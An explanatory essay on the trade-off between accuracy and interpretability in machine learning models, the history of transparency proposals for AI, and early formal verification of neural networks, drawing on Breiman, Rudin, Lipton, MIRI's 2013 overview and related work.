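# Accuracy, interpretability and early formal verification of neural networks

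## What do accuracy, interpretability and verification mean for a learned model?

A learned model is a function from inputs to outputs. Engineers choose its general form, and a fitting procedure then sets its numerical parameters so that the outputs match a collection of examples. Such models estimate the chance that a tumour is malignant, sort images, or compute the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints. Some of the most accurate models, such as neural networks and large ensembles (which combine the outputs of many simpler models), are also among the hardest to understand, so engineers have been reluctant to use them where an error could injure or kill someone.

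Two lines of work grew out of this reluctance. One looks for models or rules that a person can read. The other, formal verification, leaves the model as it is and tries to prove mathematically that its outputs meet a stated requirement for every input in a stated set. Both predate the current generation of AI, and the first proofs about trained neural networks date from the mid-1990s.

### Fitting a model and measuring its accuracy

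Linear regression is the simplest case. From p input features, i.e. measured quantities such as age or blood pressure, the model computes

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ

and fitting means choosing the weights w that minimise the sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and the true ones. Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, count this among the few learning problems with a closed formula for the best weights. For most other models a computer has to search for good parameters step by step.

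A close fit to the examples does not show that a model will do well on new ones, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce the noise in the examples along with the signal. This is called overfitting. Faouzi and Colliot compare it to learning a textbook by heart, which lets a student solve only the exercises in that book. To guard against overfitting, engineers usually fit the model on a training set and count its mistakes on a separate test set. Test error is the share of test examples the model gets wrong, and accuracy is the share it gets right. Both estimate how the model will do on further inputs from the same source as the test set, but they are much less informative about inputs from other sources.

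Many models output a probability or a score, and their accuracy then depends on the threshold for turning it into a yes-or-no decision. The AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate it with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data covered 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour, which makes 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign case. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked about 91% of those pairs correctly.

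The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the 10% threshold that doctors often use for recommending advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUC, however high, is enough by itself to make a model useful. Researchers often compare a readable model with an opaque one by the gap in their AUCs, but that gap does not show whether anybody would make better decisions with the higher-scoring model.

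### The main families of models

Logistic regression adapts the linear model to yes-or-no questions. It passes the weighted sum through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the prediction. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a three-rule example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm learned these rules from data. A decision tree arranges such conditions in branches. Each node compares one feature with a threshold, and the path ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction.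 At each node, the fitting procedure picks the feature and threshold that make the two resulting groups of examples as uniform as possible.

Additive models keep the sum of the linear model but replace each weighted feature with a learned curve, f(x) = w₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ). Some also include terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how the predicted risk changes between ages 40 and 80.

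Random forests and boosted trees are ensembles. A random forest grows many trees and averages their predictions. Each tree uses a random subset of the training examples and, at each node, a random subset of the features. *Mastering AI* (2024) describes boosting as building models one after another, with extra weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong.

A neural network consists of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant b and applies an activation function φ to the result:

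h = φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Two common choices for φ are the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The sigmoid is a smooth curve, whereas the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a difference that matters a good deal for proofs. A single neuron with a sigmoid is just logistic regression. A network with one hidden layer feeds the same n inputs to m neurons and takes a weighted sum of their outputs:

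f(x) = c + v₁h₁ + … + vₘhₘ, where hⱼ = φ(wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ)

Deep networks stack several such layers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, cites a 1989 theorem that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function. However, they need many parameters to do so. The formula above has m(n + 2) + 1 parameters, so a network with a 28-by-28-pixel image as input and a hundred hidden neurons already has 78,601, few of which mean anything on their own.

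### What people mean by "interpretable"

A model is interpretable if its designer has constrained its computation so that a person can follow it. The opposite is a black box, whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow. Rudin notes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. By this definition, a three-line rule list is a black box to a defendant if the company that sells it will not publish it.

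"Follow" can mean several things, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word "interpretability" without an agreed meaning. In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a person can work through the whole model by hand, from input to prediction, in a reasonable time. The three-rule list meets this standard. A weaker sense, which he calls decomposability, requires that a person can understand the model's parts. A tree node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model for the strength of an association. A person can't hold an additive model with forty curves in mind at once, but can understand each curve separately.

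A model's parts can look clear and still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. To be interpretable, a model also needs meaningful inputs, which rules out models with heavily engineered features, even if their arithmetic is simple.

A model's family also does not determine how transparent it is. Lipton argues that linear models with very many features, unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree's size can grow much faster than the length of one path through it. A full tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, so hardly anyone could describe what the whole tree does, even though tracing a single patient through it takes only ten comparisons.

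Other researchers leave the model opaque and explain it afterwards with a second one. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describe two popular methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one input, and SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide a prediction among the features. According to Lipton, this approach is attractive because it doesn't require giving up accuracy. However, the explanation is separate from the original model and may not match what that model computes, which is central to Rudin's case against relying on such explanations in high-stakes decisions.

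None of these senses has an agreed measure, so most studies use a count as a proxy. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) defined "model size" as the number of coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a tree, or rules in a rule-based model. How hard a model of size ten is to read therefore depends on its type, since one rule may contain several conditions. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and chose not to compare interpretability across families. Within a family, they counted non-zero coefficients or tree nodes. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) used a proxy that applies across families. It counted the features that affect the output, the interactions between them, and the features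 whose effect is not always in the same direction.

It is uncertain whether such counts track human understanding. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) cautions that practitioners may not always find models with better proxy scores more interpretable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people directly, recording how often survey participants correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, but noted that no set protocol exists for such tests. In practice, researchers decide how complex a model can be and still count as interpretable. Billa and colleagues, for instance, capped their ordinary decision trees at six levels because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Any estimate of how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability depends on this choice, and a cap of ten levels could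 well give a different estimate.

### Testing and proof

A low test error does not show what a model does on untested inputs. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella proved bounds for the kind of network that predicts the position of a robot's hand from the angles of its joints. These angles vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. If an arm has six joints that each turn through 180 degrees, testing a million inputs on an even grid covers only ten angles per joint, spaced 20 degrees apart.

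Random sampling gives a better guarantee, though a statistical one. If a share p of inputs fails, then n random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After a million random tests without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three inputs in a million fail, provided the arm in use meets the same mix of inputs as in the test. They still cannot rule out any particular failure. Three ReLU neurons are enough to build one that testing would almost certainly miss:

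f(x) = (k/d) · [ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − d) + ReLU(x − a − 2d)]

This function is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2d, where it rises to the height k and falls back to zero. If that interval covers a billionth of the input range, a million random tests will miss it with a probability of 99.9%, and k can be arbitrarily large. Training may never produce a spike like this, but passing every test does not rule it out. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a 2009 remark by Nusser that gives much the same reason for the suspicion of neural networks in safety-related work. Nusser says that even where accuracy on the available data is very high, nobody can feasibly prove good performance on all possible input combinations.

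A proof starts from a property, which is a precise statement about the model's outputs over a whole set of inputs. For the robot arm, the property might be that the predicted position stays within given limits for all joint angles in a given range. In symbols, A ≤ f(x) ≤ B for every x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ at each joint i. The property is false if there is even one counterexample, a setting of the joints within the range for which the predicted position falls outside the limits. Testing can't prove that no counterexample exists, however many tests pass.

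Reasoning about a whole range of inputs at once can prove a property for every input in that range. Albarghouthi introduces neural networks with a small example, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which can represent an arm with one joint here. If the angle x is between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between −1 and 3. Because the ReLU never decreases as its input grows, the output is between 0 and 3. These two steps cover infinitely many angles. If the property were instead that the output never exceeds 2, it would be false, and x = 0.8, where the output is 2.6, would be a counterexample.

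A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs automatically. It is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness this way, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier complete if it declares every true property true. Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "true" is complete in the second sense.

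Some verifiers deliberately give up completeness. Albarghouthi shows how to replace the sigmoid with a looser shape that contains it, for example by allowing any output between 0.5 and 0.73 when the input is between 0 and 1. If the arm's limits hold for the looser network, they also hold for the real one, but a failure is inconclusive because it may come only from the extra outputs the looser shape allows.

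For safety, soundness is arguably more important than completeness, because an unsound verifier can certify an arm that leaves its limits, while an incomplete one leaves engineers without an answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) explains that a counterexample to a supposedly proved property shows that the verifier is unsound, but that soundness is difficult to test when no other tool can find a counterexample.

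Even a sound proof usually applies to an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers. Computers round, and *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that a guarantee for the theoretical network may fail for the deployed one. The proof also shows only that the network has the stated property. A network that predicts the same harmless position for every setting of the joints would satisfy the limits for the arm but be useless for controlling it.

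## Why are the most accurate models often the hardest to understand?

### Averaging many trees

A single decision tree is easy to read but unstable. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman, the Berkeley statistician who developed random forests, reports that removing a random 2 to 3% of the training examples could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. The prediction for a particular patient therefore depends partly on which examples happened to be in the training set.

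Statisticians measure this instability by the variance of a prediction, which is how much it would vary if the same procedure were run on many fresh training sets. The expected squared error consists of variance, bias (the error that remains in the average of all those predictions) and noise in the outcomes. According to the textbook chapter *Random Forests*, deep trees have fairly low bias but high variance, so they gain a lot from averaging.

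A short calculation gives the size of the gain. Suppose that B trees each predict with variance s², and that any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of all B² covariances divided by B². A tree's covariance with itself is s², which occurs B times, and the other B(B − 1) covariances are r·s² each. So

variance of the average = [B·s² + B(B − 1)·r·s²] / B² = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/B

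With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and B = 100, the variance of the average is 0.3 + 0.007 = 0.307. Averaging removes more than two thirds of the variance of a single tree, and it leaves the bias unchanged because every tree has the same expected prediction. Ten times as many trees would only reduce the variance to 0.3007.

Any further gain can only come from a lower r, which is why each node in a random forest may choose only among a random subset of the features. The chapter puts the typical correlation between trees at 0.05 or lower, and at 0.05 the formula gives about 0.06. When classifying a collection of emails as spam or not spam, averaged trees without this restriction misclassified 5.4%, and a random forest misclassified 4.88%. O'Connell (2026) proves in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* that under minimal conditions the covariance between trees stays above zero, so some variance remains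 however many trees the forest has. One reason is that the trees reuse the same examples, and another is that separately grown trees tend to discover similar rules even when they share no examples.

A reader who wants to understand the average of a hundred trees has to deal with all of them, because the average is not itself a small tree. If each tree sorts 1,000 patients into leaves of five, the minimum that the inventors of random forests recommend for numerical predictions, then each tree has 200 leaves and the forest has 20,000. Even tracing one patient through the forest takes more than 750 comparisons on average.

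In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from answers to a US survey. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new data. A tree with four rules reached 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, reached 0.55, but describing it takes 32,000 rules. The researchers then selected ten rules from the ensemble and shortened them, and a weighted sum of these reached 0.50. The ten rules kept about four fifths of the ensemble's advantage over the small tree, so most of the 32,000 added little accuracy, although the researchers needed the large ensemble to find those ten.

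### Interactions between features

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a drug might lower the risk of death by ten percentage points in patients under 60 and raise it by ten points in older patients. If the two groups are equally large and equally likely to take the drug, its average effect is zero. An additive model without pair terms would show no effect, and its predictions would be wrong for everyone who takes the drug.

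A term for the pair of age and drug solves this problem, and a doctor can still read it as a small grid. But each leaf of a six-level tree can depend on six features, which are too many to draw as a grid. With 40 features there are 780 possible pairs, 9,880 triples and about 3.8 million sets of six. An ensemble uses only some of these combinations, but a reader does not know in advance which ones.

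Liu and colleagues measure complexity by both the number of rules a person must read and the number of conditions in each rule. Their method can keep a few long rules where they are needed to fit the data and shorten the rest. Restricting every rule to one or two conditions would make the model easier to read but unable to represent an effect that depends on three features.

### Features that a network learns

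In a table of patient records, people have already chosen meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. But the brightness of a single pixel is almost no help in determining whether a photograph shows a dog. An accurate image model needs intermediate quantities such as edges and textures, which a neural network learns during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a 2014 study in which Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of an image network responded to. Early layers detected edges, and deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns.

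Nothing in training favors giving each such quantity its own neuron. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and others described how a network can represent a concept by a pattern of activity over many units, called a distributed representation. Barez and colleagues also report that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

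For example, two units can represent three concepts, A, B and C, by the value pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows in a plane 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies the current pair by that concept's pair, adds the two products, and applies a ReLU. The result is 1 if the concept is present and max(0, −0.5) = 0 if one of the others is. As long as only one concept occurs at a time, the network loses nothing by packing three concepts into two units. But someone looking only at the first unit could not tell B from C, and someone looking only at the second could not tell A from no concept at all.

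In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when training discourages such packing. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The part that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string.

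At a fixed total number of parameters, models with more zero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Larger models did better on both measures, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Circuit size is only a proxy for understanding, but the researchers also worked through three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the individual weights in sparse models can be explained, which is not true of ordinary models.

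Another approach makes the network pass all its information through a list of concepts that people named beforehand. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy suffers if the list leaves out something relevant. Later versions recover the accuracy by letting the network pass extra information alongside the named concepts, but nobody knows what the extra information means.

### Why a trade-off is possible but not guaranteed

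Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the models in a class H as interpretable, for instance all trees with at most four levels. Call this subset H′, and let R(h) be the probability that model h misclassifies a new case. Then

min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H′

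because the best model in H′ is also in H. This is the strongest general argument for a trade-off, and it is quite weak. It would hold just as well for a subset picked at random, and the two sides may be equal.

It also concerns the best model in each class, which nobody has. Engineers have the model ĥ that fits their m training examples best. Its error consists of the lowest error possible in the class, called the approximation error, and an excess called the estimation error, which arises because the examples are a limited sample:

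R(ĥ) = min R(h) + [R(ĥ) − min R(h)]

If every model in the class has a training error within g of its true error, the estimation error is at most 2g. This is because the fitted model does at least as well on the training set as the model with the lowest true error, and the training error of each is off by at most g. In statistical learning theory, g shrinks roughly as √(d/m), where m is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. A subset of the class never has a larger VC dimension than the whole class, so its guarantee is at least as good.

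Either model can be more accurate, depending on the amount of data. Suppose, for illustration, that the lowest possible error is 8% in the large class and 10% in the interpretable one. With a few hundred examples, estimation might add 7 points of error in the large class and 2 in the interpretable one, so the interpretable model would be more accurate, with 12% error against 15%. With a million examples, estimation might add almost nothing to either, and the interpretable model's error would be about two points higher. If the interpretable class also contained a model with 8% error, there would be no trade-off even with a million examples.

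Scarce data do not always favour the simpler class of models, though. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the estimation error on a particular problem can be far below the worst case. One way to reduce this error is to average many deep trees in a random forest, which removes much of their variance while keeping their flexibility.

Finding an accurate model can also take more computation if the model must be interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues consider formulas of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each part joins yes-or-no conditions by "and", such as "smoker and over 60". Even if such a formula fits the data perfectly, no efficient algorithm can reliably find an accurate one of this form, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. But every such formula is equivalent to a long list of clauses "u or v or w" that must all hold. If a program treats each possible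 clause as a new feature, it can learn an accurate list efficiently. Twenty original features give up to 64,000 new ones. The program can therefore find only a long accurate formula, even though a short one exists.

### Breiman's case for accuracy first

Breiman spent thirteen years as a consultant before he returned to university, and he thought academic statisticians cared too little about prediction. He estimated that 98% of them started by assuming a simple formula for how nature produced the data, while the other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a model by its accuracy on new cases.

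He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after the principle of preferring simpler explanations. He wrote, "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He based the trees' A+ on his experience of showing a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, with one branch for a slow district. As he was leaving, he heard a judge say he had always known that district was dragging its feet.

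Breiman based the grades for prediction on ten data sets. For the five smaller ones, he held out a random tenth of the examples, fitted both models to the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. The five larger ones came with separate test sets.

| Data set | Examples | Features | Error of single tree (%) | Error of forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 699 | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
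| Ionosphere | 351 | 34 | 11.2 | 5.5 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 214 | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Soybean | 683 | 35 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Letters | 15,000 | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 4,435 | 36 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Shuttle | 43,500 | 9 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| DNA | 2,000 | 60 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 7,291 | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

The forest was more accurate every time, but by very different margins. On the diabetes data it was only 1.1 points better, which hardly seems enough to justify giving up a readable tree. The largest gap, 10.9 points, was for handwritten digits, where the features are pixels. A neural network designed for those digits did better still, with an error of 5.1%. The table compares forests with only one kind of readable model, so it can't show that forests beat every readable model.

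Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why." He argued that the aim of an analysis is reliable information about how the features relate to the outcome, and that an accurate black box can supply this. His main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 features each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for a random forest.

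To find out which features mattered, he shuffled the values of one feature at a time among patients that a tree had not seen in training, and recorded how much the forest's error rose. Shuffling features 12 and 17 raised the error most. A forest trained on either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. The coefficients of the logistic regression pointed instead to features 7 and 11. A logistic regression on just those two had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives.

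The example supports Breiman's claim that the readable model had given misleading information, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy requires complexity. A forest with a single feature is a curve that a doctor could plot, and its error was within two percentage points of the full forest's, a difference of about three patients out of 155. Logistic regression on feature 12 alone had an error of 15.7%, lower than with all 19 features, which can happen when a smaller class of models reduces the estimation error. Breiman chose the feature partly using data from the same patients, so these figures may somewhat understate the errors of the single-feature models.

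### What the statisticians replied

The journal printed four replies with Breiman's paper. Emanuel Parzen largely agreed with it, but thought that statistics had many cultures rather than two. Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, since researchers can easily pick favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method. He added that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. It is enough for a post office that uses a program to read addresses, but Peter Gregory of the Stanford Medical School, who had studied the hepatitis data, also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also asked what it means for a feature to be "important", and Breiman conceded that the term had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

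Breiman's general answer to Efron was that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept the equations of quantum mechanics although they are hard to interpret. I would not put much weight on this analogy, because a random forest can't be written in a few lines as those equations can.

D. R. Cox disagreed most. He accepted that a black box may be best for prediction when conditions stay the same, as in short-term flood forecasting. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent. Cox argued that these predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed that simple models can help where data are scarce or only indirectly relevant, but he did not agree that statisticians should generally start from a formal model.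 Breiman measured all ten error rates on cases from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how well the models would predict under the different conditions that concerned Cox.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, denied that accuracy and interpretability always conflict. His additive scorecard used 27 borrower characteristics and 162 weights. Adding interactions did not improve its results on test data, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. It also beat a smaller, more traditional scorecard on the original test sample and on three others taken one, two and three years later. Hoadley gave no error rates and did not claim the result would hold for every data set.

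He suspected the explanation was that some of the scorecard's characteristics stood in for interactions that the model did not contain. The company's engineers had long designed such characteristics by hand, for example the number of times in the last six months that a customer was more than two months behind on payments. A neural network learns features like these in training, but the engineers had built some of them from quantities that had names. Designing such features by hand is much easier for payment records than for pixels.

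Breiman replied that the Fair, Isaac method was an exception. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that simple, accurate models like it are the norm for data with noisy outcomes, because when many different models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple.

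## What did early advocates of transparent AI propose?

Breiman wanted researchers to find the most accurate model first and study it afterwards. People who worried about the harm AI could do often proposed the opposite, that nobody should rely on a program until someone understands how it works. The earliest of these proposals were about programs written by hand.

### Programs that people can inspect

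Margaret Boden, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice in a 1977 book that MIRI quotes. The apprentice knew enough magic to set the brooms to work but not enough to stop them from flooding the castle. In *Social Implications of Intelligent Machines* (1977), she advised programmers to prepare for the day when something goes wrong and they have to find out what to stop. She wrote that their programs should be "intelligible and explicit", with comments explaining what each procedure is for and why.

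She illustrated the danger with two programming languages. In PLANNER, a programmer could name a goal, and the system would run any stored procedure whose label matched it. The code was easy to read, but it didn't show which procedure would run. A program meant to quiet a baby might hit the baby, because the information that hitting hurts could be inside the procedure and come up only once the procedure was running. CONNIVER, a later language, let a program list its options before acting, so the programmer could add a check on them.

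Boden also held that nobody can prove that a large program does exactly what its designer wants and nothing else. Where security required such a proof, she recommended building the system around small modules and proving each one separately.

One program Boden praised was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infectious diseases. It gave the same advice as a human expert in 75% of cases, and doctors could ask for its reasons and reject the advice if they found the reasons poor. But people had written MYCIN's rules, and Boden's advice is hard to apply to a neural network because no programmer knows what each weight is for well enough to write a comment on it.

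Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, extended the demand to learned models in 1988. A system meets his "weak" criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the "strong" criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. To meet the "ultra-strong" criterion, it must also teach people what it has learned, and they must then do better than people who studied only the data. Researchers could test this by giving one group of doctors patient records and another group the same records plus the learned rules, then comparing how well the two groups diagnose new patients. Even a very short list of rules would fail this test if the doctors misapplied it.

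John Fox wanted AI to have a theory of design. In *Safe expert systems* (1990), he noted growing concern about programs that supported decisions in medicine and industrial process control, and asked in the subtitle whether their builders should simulate experts or develop formal theories. In a 1993 article that MIRI quotes, he argued that engineers in many fields no longer rely on testing alone, because strong design theories let them predict how a system will fail before they build it. He thought precise specification languages and verification procedures might let AI developers do the same, but warned that the guarantees depend on how well the specifier anticipates hazards.

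Nusser's doctoral thesis, *Robust learning in safety-related domains* (2009), applied similar standards to machine learning. In the passages MIRI quotes, it calls for transparent models that experts can validate wherever a wrong decision could injure people and often could not be undone. *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications* (Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann, 2008) had already described how to build such a model. It divides a yes-or-no decision among small models that each use only two or three of the inputs, so an expert can see everything a small model does in a single plot.

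The engineers first choose which examples in the available data the models must never get wrong, for instance the "no" examples. They train the first model to answer "yes" to as many "yes" examples as possible, but to no "no" examples. They then train the next model on the examples that still get a "no", and so on. The ensemble answers "yes" if at least one of its models does. In an artificial test with 150 "yes" points and 100 "no" points in three dimensions, the first model missed 53 of the "yes" points, and adding a second reduced this to four.

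This way of combining the models makes the ensemble easy to check. If each plot shows that its model outputs "no" throughout some region, the ensemble also outputs "no" there, even where there are no training examples. However, not every problem can be divided into pairs of inputs. When the researchers instead required the models to classify every "yes" point correctly, no ensemble of two-input models could solve the same test. They had to construct a fourth input from two of the original three, which makes the plot harder to interpret. They report using the basic method successfully in automotive safety electronics.

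### Muehlhauser's "common view" and his doubts about it

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led MIRI, drew on these and other authors for the institute's overview of transparency. He summarised what he called a common view, though not necessarily a consensus, that testing a black box can provide some confidence in it, but a system that people can inspect can be checked in more ways. Unfortunately, many of the most useful methods in AI are among the least transparent.

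Muehlhauser ranked logical methods among the most transparent. They represent knowledge as statements with exact meanings, usually written by hand, and some systems built this way are suitable for formal verification. Engineers had already applied formal verification to flight control systems, pacemakers and compilers, though rarely to a whole system. Bowen and Hinchey reported in 1995 that formal methods had been applied to only about a tenth of CICS, a project often cited as a major success of those methods.

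Statistical methods vary more in transparency. Muehlhauser quoted Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, a complicated neural network reached a judgment. They considered decision trees and Bayesian networks much more transparent, so an auditor might be able to discover the reasons for a judgment. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Muehlhauser only partly agreed, because he thought a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept is not necessarily more transparent than a large neural network.

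Evolutionary methods mutate and recombine candidate solutions semi-randomly and keep those that score best. Melanie Mitchell wrote in 1998 that evolved programs are often very long and full of irrelevant parts, and that it is sometimes almost impossible to find the part that solves the problem. Muehlhauser therefore placed complex evolved solutions near the opaque end of the transparency spectrum.

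The evidence for this ranking was thin. It consisted mostly of researchers' opinions, along with a 2003 graph by Schultz and Cronin that plotted a handful of methods by their transparency and by how flexible and widely useful they were. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the sample was tiny but thought the trend held more broadly.

He concluded that the common view is a reason to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. This is a case of "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that make other technologies safer. But he had three doubts about the common view.

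A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but this may not hold for 100,000 of each. At ten seconds per rule, someone would need about 280 hours to read 100,000 rules, and would still have to consider how about five billion pairs of them interact. Muehlhauser pointed out that people can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of a statement X, which is not always possible with a set of rules. When he presented the overview on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that this works only if someone knows which node stands for X. Another pointed out that many queries combine several nodes.

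He also questioned whether the categories predict transparency, since logical systems and Bayesian networks can express the same probabilistic model. If the categories don't predict it, funding "logical methods" would be a poor way to make AI more transparent.

Finally, he asked how much transparency depends on the user interface rather than the system. He mentioned Iran Air Flight 655, which a US warship shot down partly because the ship's missile system had an unclear interface. If a good interface can make an opaque system much clearer, better inspection tools might be worth more than switching to other methods. This would weaken the case for investing in transparent methods, but not for making opaque ones more transparent.

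The forum's readers also disagreed about whether transparency helps with safety. One argued that reviewers who can read the code trust its comments and variable names and test less thoroughly. He proposed that two teams write the same program separately and test each other's version without seeing the code. Another reader cited quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists, as a counterexample. Quicksort would pass a test on a thousand large random lists, but on a few rare orderings its running time grows with the square of the list's length. An attacker who studies the code can construct such an ordering.

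A third reader said that a system is transparent if people can prove how it behaves. By that definition, a neural network could count as transparent even if nobody can follow its computation. Engineers would then have to decide whether they want to understand the network or only know that it has certain properties.

### M-of-N rules

Rule extraction derives if-then rules or a decision tree from an existing neural network to make the network readable. Researchers judge the result by its size, its accuracy on new cases, and its fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network.

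Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a switch. A sigmoid neuron outputs a value near 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is well above a threshold, and near 0 if it is well below. If the inputs are also near 0 or 1, the neuron is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than the threshold.

Earlier methods searched for all combinations of inputs sufficient to turn a neuron on, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional input. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Many such rules are variations on the same pattern. For example, if a neuron turns on whenever at least three of seven conditions hold, listing the combinations takes 35 rules. A single M-of-N rule, "at least 3 of these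 7", replaces them all.

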